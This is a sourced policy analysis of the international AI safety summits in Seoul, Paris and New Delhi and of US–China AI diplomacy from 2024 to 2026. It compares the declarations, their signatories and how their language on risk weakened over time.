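Some accounts misreport China's part in the statements. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reported that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement, but both governments' lists contradict this. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, says China "refrain[ed]" from signing the leaders' Declaration, but China was probably never asked to sign it. According to CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. South Korea's presidential office named the G7 countries, Australia and Singapore as the governments invited to the leaders' session, according to *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024), an Associated Press report published by Michigan Public. The office said that China did not plan to take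 part in that session but would send a representative to the ministers' meeting.

Governments could endorse the ministerial statement without attending the Seoul summit. Eight of the endorsers, including Israel, Kenya and the Netherlands, are not on the list of participants. Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement, and they are not on the list either. China was the only government that attended but did not endorse the statement.

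### Why China did not endorse the statement

Beijing does not seem to have given a reason. The foreign ministry held press conferences the day before the ministers met and the day after, and neither transcript mentions the summit (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 21, 2024* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 23, 2024* (2024)). At the first, spokesperson Wang Wenbin was asked about the previous week's talks on AI with American officials in Geneva. He said China was ready to communicate with the United States about reducing risks, so Beijing was not avoiding the subject altogether.

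China may have disliked the content. The ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that were developed in their own countries and could pose severe risks, and they planned to share evaluation datasets. As with the testing agreement at Bletchley, China may not have wanted outsiders to examine its best models. It may also have objected to the references to human rights and "shared values".

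The passages on weapons and human oversight are less likely to have been the obstacle, because China's own Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for more controllable AI and for keeping it out of terrorists' hands. At the ministers' session, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, urged governments to go further. He wanted them to agree on international "red lines", test models continuously for signs of approaching them, and prepare responses in advance. He mentioned a recent meeting in Beijing at which Bengio and other leading scientists had agreed on five red lines, which covered deception and autonomous replication. Tse does not speak for the Chinese government, but he also told the ministers that a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for some dangers, so the idea of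 such testing was not new to Beijing.

Another explanation is that China objects to rules made by Western-led groups outside the United Nations. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion article in China Daily, Li and Li (2024) attributed China's absence from recent AI coalitions to an "intention to distance itself from the Global West-centric efforts to set global norms", rather than to indifference to safety. They also noted that a declaration issued in Shanghai in July 2024 supported the UN as the main venue for governing AI. Li and Li were giving their own views, mainly about the network of safety institutes, but their account fits what happened that September at a different summit in Seoul, on military AI. Fox News reported that China sent a delegation but did not back the final blueprint, although it had backed a similar text the year before. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman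 gave no reason and referred journalists to the Global AI Governance Initiative.

An objection in principle to statements made outside the UN cannot be the complete explanation, because China endorsed the main statements at both Bletchley and Paris, and neither was a UN meeting.

The order of events in Seoul better explains why China did not endorse the ministers' statement. At Bletchley, all the governments agreed the Declaration on the first day and the like-minded group met on the second. In Seoul the smaller group met first. The ministers then began their statement by "building upon" the three priorities discussed on the first day, and promised "actionable items to implement them". By endorsing it, China would have agreed to carry out an agenda from a meeting it had apparently not been invited to. The priorities themselves were harmless enough, but China insists on equal rights in AI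 and would have had reason to resent how they were chosen.

The cause could also have been procedural. Chinese officials may not have had time to clear a fairly technical text with every ministry concerned, or the delegates may have lacked the authority to accept late changes. But eight governments apparently gave their approval remotely, and New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, so a delay in Beijing need not have been permanent.

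The format seems the most likely main reason that China's name is missing, perhaps combined with reluctance about external evaluations. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and an account from one of the negotiators could easily overturn it. If it is right, the missing name is weak evidence about whether Chinese officials worry about AI that copies itself or deceives people. The two countries' formal positions still differed, since the United States had endorsed a description of AI evading human oversight and China had not.

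### The companies' own thresholds

On 21 May, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which go further on thresholds than the ministers' statement. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out when severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If it could not keep the risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government said companies would take input from their home governments "as appropriate", but each company would set its own thresholds, so one could release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

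The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai was among the original 16. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, including two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai. Zhipu would probably not have made a public promise at a foreign summit if it had expected Beijing to disapprove. This is another modest reason to doubt that the idea of thresholds deterred the Chinese government.

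The companies had promised to publish their frameworks before the French summit in February 2025. The same paper counts eight of the 20 signatories as having broken that commitment. None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework by November 2025.

### What became of the governments' thresholds

Governments never agreed on the thresholds they had promised to work on, and the Paris statement of February 2025 contains none. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the following month, made its own proposals. It also notes that in October 2024 the Biden administration called on federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI in national security, a step the United States took alone. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that no authoritative and universally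 accepted set of thresholds of the kind described in Seoul yet existed.

One reason may be that the ministers tied their deadline to the summit in France, whose host planned to cover more than safety. Officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics. The ministers also had not put any government or institution in charge of drafting the proposals.

The work would have been difficult in any case. Researchers can test how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, although this is awkward to do safely, but they cannot determine by experiment how much help is too much. To decide that, governments would have to agree on how much danger to accept in return for AI's benefits, and a country that fears falling behind may accept more than one that is comfortably ahead. Some of the pressure for common limits now comes from outside government. *Open Problems in AI Risk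 Modeling* mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign whose signatories want clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that no country should accept.

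## The Paris statement of February 2025 and the New Delhi declaration that followed

Governments had promised proposals on risk thresholds for the summit that opened at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 February 2025. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and shared the chair with India. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. About 60 governments, including China's, endorsed a statement that contains almost nothing about dangerous AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse it, but a year later in New Delhi both endorsed a declaration that contains even less about risk.

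### The six priorities

The Paris statement listed six priorities. The first three were to make AI accessible enough to narrow the digital divide between countries, to keep it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and to help innovation thrive without a few companies dominating the market. The other three were to use AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets, to make it sustainable, and to coordinate international governance.

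Three initiatives accompanied the list. Nine countries (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) founded a platform for "public interest AI" to provide data, computing power, training and money for projects that markets might neglect. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

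A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Bletchley Declaration had left out military AI without saying so.

### What remained of the safety language

The word "risks" occurs once in the Paris statement, where the signatories promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity".

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
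|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Mainly frontier AI | AI in general, for civil uses |
| Worst outcome | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing |
| Misuse | "potential intentional misuse" | Nothing |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Areas of particular concern | Nothing |
| Disinformation | A risk that frontier AI might amplify | "the risks of AI to information integrity" |
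| Developers | "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | A note of the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits |
| Shared evidence | Joint research on frontier risks | Support for a UN scientific panel on AI |

The Paris statement still includes safety as a general value. It says that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and it lists safety among governance questions alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. Technology companies also use "trust and safety" to mean moderating content and dealing with abusive users. Some delegations may have understood the phrase in that narrower sense, since the promise about information integrity follows two sentences later.

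The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety. They neither repeated nor retracted what governments had agreed there. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the statement "builds on" the earlier declarations. This overstates the connection, since the signatories added nothing to the earlier work on severe risks and did not mention the thresholds. They also did not mention the new International AI Safety Report.

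### Three versions of the text

Journalists and officials had seen the text before the summit began. Transformer published a complete draft, dated 30 January, in *Leaked*, and it matches the final statement almost word for word. A second version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), went to EU member states' delegations on 7 February.

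The paragraph on safety is identical in all three versions. The final text replaces "XX countries" in the 7 February version with "over 100 countries" and adds two footnotes, one naming the founders of the platform and the other referring to a UN summit on the information society. It also changes a sentence in the paragraph on governance. The version that the EU delegations read included "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, the signatories "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums where governments examine the subject.

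The final sentence was already in the January draft. Negotiators may have tried the stronger wording for a few days and then returned to the January version, or the Council's document may contain text older than its date suggests. The document is a revised note, and the only change it lists is "a minor update in the title".

According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a group of 29 states, together with companies, international organisations and civil society groups, had met for seven months to prepare the mapping. The group's co-chairs, the Indian official Singh and the French official Verdier, made this separate statement under their own names. As with a chair's summary, other governments could then let the work go ahead without endorsing it. One of them may have objected that the map looked like a plan for more AI governance, although there is no public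 record of this.

If governments argued about catastrophic risk, they had therefore finished by 30 January, ten days after Trump took office.

### Why the subject changed

Since at least the middle of 2024, France had resisted the way the United States and Britain were treating AI as a security problem. The Carnegie Endowment wrote about this resistance that July, saying that security rules could concentrate AI development in a few countries and that France would have to persuade others it was not merely protecting its own companies. The French government's AI commission had called existential risks hypothetical.

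Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired that commission, organised the summit as Emmanuel Macron's special envoy. She told the opening ceremony that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of AI applications, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily, *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Bouverot had also told the news agency AFP, in remarks carried by The News International, that she did not want to talk "only about the risks" when there were also opportunities.

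People can want to discuss AI's opportunities without thinking its dangers are imaginary. But Bouverot had gone further and said there was "no evidence" for catastrophic risks, according to Transformer. That is a stronger claim than the commission's, because experiments can provide some evidence about whether a hypothetical danger could happen, even if it never has.

Money was another reason not to put human extinction on the programme, since Macron was trying to attract investors. He announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a plan to raise €200 billion for Europe. The Associated Press reported that the organisers hoped the summit would make Europe a credible competitor in an industry dominated by the United States and China (*JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*,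 Dayton Daily News). Macron also advertised France's nuclear power stations as a source of electricity for data centres, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug".

India and the wider guest list also changed the agenda. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, spoke about how difficult it was to avoid leaving the "global South" behind, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", in a speech published by the United Nations. Most of the countries represented in Paris had no prospect of building a frontier model soon, so access to computing power and trained people was more pressing for them than whether the next American model might deceive its developers. But Modi also called for global efforts to set standards that would "address risks and build trust".

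The new agenda suited China, although *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that the country's endorsement surprised some observers. The statement includes much of what the Chinese delegation had asked for at Bletchley: help for developing countries, a role for the United Nations and support for open models. The signatories also listed the 2025 World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai, among the next milestones. China did not have to accept anything like the external evaluations in the Seoul ministers' text.

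Safety was still part of the programme. "Trust in AI" was one of the summit's five themes, and Krishnamurthy, in *AI Action Summit*, writes that the theme was meant to build trust based on a scientific consensus about safety and security. Australian officials worked in that track on the safety institutes, the scientific report and the companies' commitments. The international network of safety institutes held its second meeting during the summit.

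But this work took place well away from the leaders. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, recalled in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations had hurriedly arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority.

### The signatories

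Press reports put the number of signatories between 57 and 61, partly because there was more than one official list. In the version that the French president's press office issued on 11 February, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered entries in its list of signatories. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries. The other 15 entries include the United Nations, the OECD, the French university Sciences Po and Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models.

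The Canadian government's copy of the text, from the AI Action Summit (2025), omits the companies and most of the organisations. It lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries. The European Union and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60, which is probably the source of the "60 countries" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported 61 countries. Neither official list matches that number. The European Commission is entry 61 on the French list, so the count may have stopped there. The total may also have changed during the day, because *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, reported that the French president's office said more countries might sign in the hours after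 the summit.

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Paris list, like the United States and Britain. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process had refused to sign, but he did not name them. A country could also be missing because its government sent nobody with the authority to agree.

### The American refusal

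JD Vance, the US vice president, spoke to the leaders on the second day for about 15 minutes, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). It was his first trip abroad in office. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", The Journal quoted him as saying, which he added had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". Most reports highlighted his line that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", which also introduces the full text in The Spectator's *Read*.

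Vance aimed most of his criticism at Europe. He said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He complained that the EU's privacy rules burdened small companies and that its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, made American firms police what adults could read. He also said that AI must stay free of "ideological bias".

Vance then warned against partnerships with "authoritarian regimes" that export cheap, subsidised technology. He said a country that accepted such a deal would be chaining itself to a master that wanted to "seize your information infrastructure". He did not name China, whose vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away. Vance left before von der Leyen gave her speech.

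The speech is good evidence of the new administration's priorities but much weaker evidence of its threat assessment. A government can think hand-wringing is a poor response to a danger without having decided how large the danger is.

The American government did not immediately explain why it would not sign. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the United Nations or the environmental effects of AI. *The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre, lists the same three objections. CSIS heard that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These accounts are second-hand but largely compatible.

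They also fit the text of the final statement, which mentions the environment, refers repeatedly to the UN, and has "inclusive" in its title. Of the three subjects in the Times report, only existential risk is absent, and the French organisers had not wanted to include it. If the report is right, France conceded that subject and kept the other two, which mattered to most of its guests.

CSIS observed that the Trump administration clearly agreed with Macron about talking less about risk and more about investment. Weak safety language was therefore not the reason the United States refused to sign, and overly strong safety language probably wasn't either. The statement contained very little about safety, so the list of signatories does not show that China cared about AI safety in February 2025 and the United States did not.

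### The British refusal

Britain had the opposite complaint. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, called the leaked draft "platitudes" because it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. This is a fair description of the text. Britain had built its position in AI diplomacy on those two subjects. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was still describing the loss of control over advanced AI as a catastrophe to avoid "at all costs", and the government renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit.

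Many people nevertheless suspected that Britain was following the Americans. On the day, the prime minister's spokesperson said only that Britain would sign what was in its national interest, and claimed to be unaware of the American reasons. Downing Street later insisted, "This isn't about the US". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, struggled to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data wondered whether it was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump". UKAI, a trade body, approved of the refusal partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

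Birtwistle's point is less damaging than it looks, since Britain objected to what the text lacked. But a text that falls short is usually still worth signing if signing has no drawbacks. Britain endorsed two other initiatives in Paris, on sustainable AI and on cybersecurity, so it was not boycotting the summit. A wish not to stand apart from Washington would help to explain why it refused to sign over an ordinary diplomatic disappointment. Before the summit, Bradley thought that signing would not be in the Trump administration's interest, and that if the Americans declined, Britain should "strongly consider" declining as well.

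### A missed opportunity?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the summit's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency because the technology was moving so fast. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had urged countries not to sign the statement.

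Their argument was mainly about timing. Several heads of AI companies were predicting *artificial general intelligence*, AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, within about five years. One governance expert told Transformer that the statement should at least have declared an intention to prepare for that possibility. CSIS noted that none of the companies that had produced the safety framework they promised in Seoul presented it at the summit. They showed off new products instead.

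The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit*, by contrast, welcomed the move away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. An article published by eTrade for all called the summit a success that had rebalanced the debate. Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that the communiqué mattered far less than the new, funded institutions, such as the public interest foundation Current AI.

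MacCarthy (2025) offered the most combative defence in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. He argued that fears of extinction had always distracted governments from real and urgent risks, and that "AI safety" had become a vague term that let politicians avoid either endorsing or dismissing those fears. He thought the United States and Britain should have signed because Paris was a chance to marginalise such fears for good.

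This is hard to accept as a defence of the statement, given MacCarthy's own list of real risks, which includes amateurs developing chemical or biological weapons, new kinds of cyberattack, and disinformation. The governments in Paris mentioned only disinformation. By dropping the subject of severe risk, the drafters also left out dangers that MacCarthy wanted them to concentrate on.

The statement did little about present harms either. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, pointed out that it contained no means of holding companies accountable for them. On jobs and energy, the signatories mostly agreed to gather information. Olson, a technology columnist, described the 799-word text as vague and full of platitudes. The statement's defenders have a stronger case on access, where at least nine governments had founded something.

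Some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of asking for an end to the summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh instead advised against steering the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's aims, because he thought mixing extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would produce weak results on all of them. He wrote that governments should discuss the most dangerous models separately, in a smaller process with security experts, which the Trump administration might also find easier to accept.

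### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its event the AI Impact Summit. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has sections on seven themes, which the hosts called *chakras*: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in it.

The governments came closest to a warning in the section on secure and trusted AI, where they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They did not say what those aspects were, and "security" could mean protecting an AI system from hackers, protecting a country from people who misuse AI, or both. The governments also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". They recognised a "Trusted AI Commons" too,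 a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice that anyone could use.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration. In most sections the governments "take note" of a charter, a network or a set of principles, which commits them to even less than welcoming it would. The declaration does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

The New Delhi declaration also avoids much of the language that the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not mention the United Nations, human rights, diversity or gender, or use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable". It replaces the Paris statement's goal of making AI sustainable for the planet with one of making it energy efficient. It also includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty", which Washington and Beijing could both support. India may have chosen this wording to bring the United States back, although a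 host that wanted as many signatures as possible might have chosen similar wording without American pressure.

Governments had settled the text before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to an EU working party on 10 February, differs from the final version only in small corrections of grammar and spelling. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it. The hosts probably used the extra time to collect endorsements rather than to negotiate wording.

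The New Delhi declaration had 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations on 21 February 2026, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). An Indian embassy's copy lists 89 endorsements, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it seems to date from between the two announcements. Two of the 89 are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, which leaves 87 countries. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, two more countries than the embassy's list contains.

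The United States, China and the United Kingdom all endorsed the declaration, as did Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. A text that the last four could accept within days of each other was unlikely to contain anything demanding.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration casts doubt on the reasons it gave for not signing the Paris statement. The declaration offers no more practical clarity on global governance than the Paris statement, and it covers security only in a few general phrases. By the standard it applied in February 2025, Britain should have refused again. The obvious difference is that the United States signed this time. Britain may also have had other reasons, such as wanting good relations with India or expecting less from summit declarations.

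The New Delhi declaration continued the move away from risk seen in Paris. The Paris hosts had dropped catastrophic risk but kept a paragraph on safety, and a year later that paragraph was gone too. Governments may still have been worried. India had chosen themes that left little room for the subject, and a delegation with serious concerns about loss of control had nothing to gain by blocking a text about skills and energy. But the endorsements are discouraging for anyone who hoped the summits would gradually turn Bletchley's warning into something firmer. New Delhi was the first summit since Bletchley at which both the United States and China endorsed the main text, and its declaration was the first main summit text that did not mention risk at all.

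## US–China talks and paired UN resolutions on AI, 2024 to 2026

While the summits were moving away from risk, American and Chinese officials were discussing it with each other. They held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That year each country also steered a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly with the other's support. In September 2026 the two governments announced a new dialogue, which grew out of their trade talks, and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents.

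The US and China have so far not published a joint assessment of any danger from AI. Two governments talking privately ought to be able to agree on more than a summit can, because they do not need wording that sixty delegations will accept.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks on 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, at a meeting in Woodside, California. The White House described the talks as a way to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. The Chinese government listed a dialogue on AI among several areas of cooperation and put less emphasis on risk. Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting.

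American and Chinese officials met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the internet regulator, a sign that Beijing treated the meeting as more than a diplomatic courtesy.

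Before the talks, the two sides described the agenda differently. American officials told reporters they wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems. They ruled out technical cooperation, said US technology policy was not up for negotiation, and did not expect any joint result. The Chinese foreign ministry listed technological risks, global governance and other matters of concern to either side, which left room to raise the chip restrictions.

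Afterwards each government published its own readout, and there was no joint text.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | Each side's views on the risks, on governance, and on using AI for economic and social development |
| What should happen | Make AI safe, secure and trustworthy, and build a global consensus on that basis | Keep AI centred on people, and govern it mainly through the United Nations |
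| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI industry |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open, as part of managing competition | Carry out what the two presidents had agreed |

In Geneva, the Americans accused the Chinese government of misusing AI, whereas the Bletchley and Seoul texts either didn't name who might misuse it or mentioned terrorists, whom every government opposes. This makes cooperation much harder, because one side believes the other is part of the danger.

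According to the Chinese readout, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. This is the nearest thing to a shared conclusion from the meeting, and it is weaker than what the two governments had endorsed at Bletchley. Officials who had never formally discussed the subject could still learn what worried the other side, and a first meeting rarely produces more than that. But the value of such a meeting depends on what follows. In August 2024, after Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, the Chinese government said the two sides would hold a second round at an appropriate time. They had not done so when Biden left office in January 2025.

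### Two resolutions in New York

The General Assembly adopted the American resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks. Its title is *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. American officials told Reuters that the negotiations had included heated conversations, and that they had worked with China, Russia and Cuba on the text.

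The Chinese resolution followed on 1 July, also without a vote. It is called *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* and had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. "Capacity-building" here means helping poorer countries get the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said the two resolutions were complementary because the American one was more general and China's focused on capacity-building.

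The American text has more about safety. The Assembly lists what could go wrong when people design or use AI carelessly or maliciously: wider inequality between and within countries, discrimination, damage to the integrity of information, loss of privacy, accidents, and new threats from malicious actors. It asks governments to avoid systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law, and encourages them to develop safeguards and ways of testing AI. Accidents and malicious actors are the only items on the list that resemble the concerns raised at Bletchley, and the Assembly describes neither in detail. The resolution contains nothing like the Seoul ministers' description of a model evading human oversight.

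The Chinese text mostly treats safety as a quality AI should have as countries develop it. In it, the Assembly calls for training, shared knowledge, infrastructure and a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats could quote that last phrase against American export controls, but their American counterparts could accept it because it did not mention the controls and the resolution was not binding.

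Co-sponsorship is normally a good sign that a government likes a text, but here it committed each side to very little. Both resolutions cover only the non-military use of AI, and neither creates inspections, limits or a duty to pay. The Americans had put sustainable development in the title of their own draft, partly because most UN members care far more about access to AI than about frontier models. The subject of the Chinese resolution therefore already made up half of the American one. Opposing the Chinese text would have signalled to more than a hundred developing countries that Washington did not want to help them. China had a similar reason to support the American text, and it had been calling for the UN to lead on AI since 2023.

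The two resolutions are therefore good evidence that the US and China could cooperate publicly on AI when relations were poor, but not that they feared the same things. The US text was mild about danger, and the Chinese text was mainly about capacity-building.

The American government has since changed its position on the UN's role. In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI rather than rein it in, and would reject any global mechanism to control it (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). China still wants the UN to be the main forum.

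### The channel moves to the trade talks

Trump's officials took up AI with China again as part of the tariff negotiations, rather than simply reviving the Geneva meetings. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue took place during the eighth round of those consultations, in the United States, the weekend before Xi's state visit. The officials also discussed tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of their trade truce. A Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

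Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is now the main figure on the American side, and he concentrated on the incident channel at that meeting, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry, which led in Geneva, also seems to have lost its role. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the Chinese department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). She did not name it, but the commerce ministry is the obvious candidate.

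An advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators meet often and report to leaders who care about the results, whereas the Geneva delegations met once. But a dialogue held alongside tariff talks is easier to suspend during a tariff dispute, and trade officials are not the people who know most about testing models.

### The Washington announcements

The White House published the results of the state visit late on Friday 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own account on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passages from both.

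| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

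The Americans wrote as if the dialogue already existed, and their deadline would also have allowed a meeting in October. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) referred to the "next round", so the governments apparently counted the September trade talks as the first.

Both texts give the risks and the benefits equal weight and neither describes a risk, so as statements about danger they are weaker than the Bletchley Declaration. The new elements are a date for a meeting and the governments' promise to open a line of communication.

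Xi went further in his talks with Trump on 24 September, at least according to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, which Stan quotes. He said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control". He also said they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which sounds like another objection to the chip restrictions.

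The words on human control were not a new concession, since China had already called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. They are also ambiguous. A person worried about loss of control would take them to mean that people must always be able to stop a system, while an official worried about social order could take them to mean that the authorities must supervise the companies. Still, Xi chose to use part of a meeting of about 90 minutes to repeat this position to the American president.

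According to the same readout, Trump said that AI concerns "the future of humanity" and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue. It would be unwise to rely on this, because only the Chinese side has reported it. The White House had not published its own account by the following morning. Trump may have spoken more warmly in the meeting than he had in public. Hours beforehand, he had written on social media that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Earlier that month he had called fears about AI a hoax.

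### What each side says the dialogue is for

According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, immediately wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

On 28 September a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was changing its position and whether two countries could provide a framework for the whole world. The journalist said that China had argued for a broad, multilateral approach that included ethical rules and human control, while the Americans preferred a narrow one, with alerts between particular parties. The journalist added that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)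 gives the question at length.

Spokesperson Guo Jiakun did not answer directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026), his reason was that talking would help AI benefit everyone and was part of building a stable relationship with Washington.

The journalist's description seems right. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, and the two governments announced something close to it. China accepted this without dropping its own programme, which it can still pursue at the UN. The two governments can therefore run the channel together while disagreeing about whether it is a first step towards international rules or a substitute for them.

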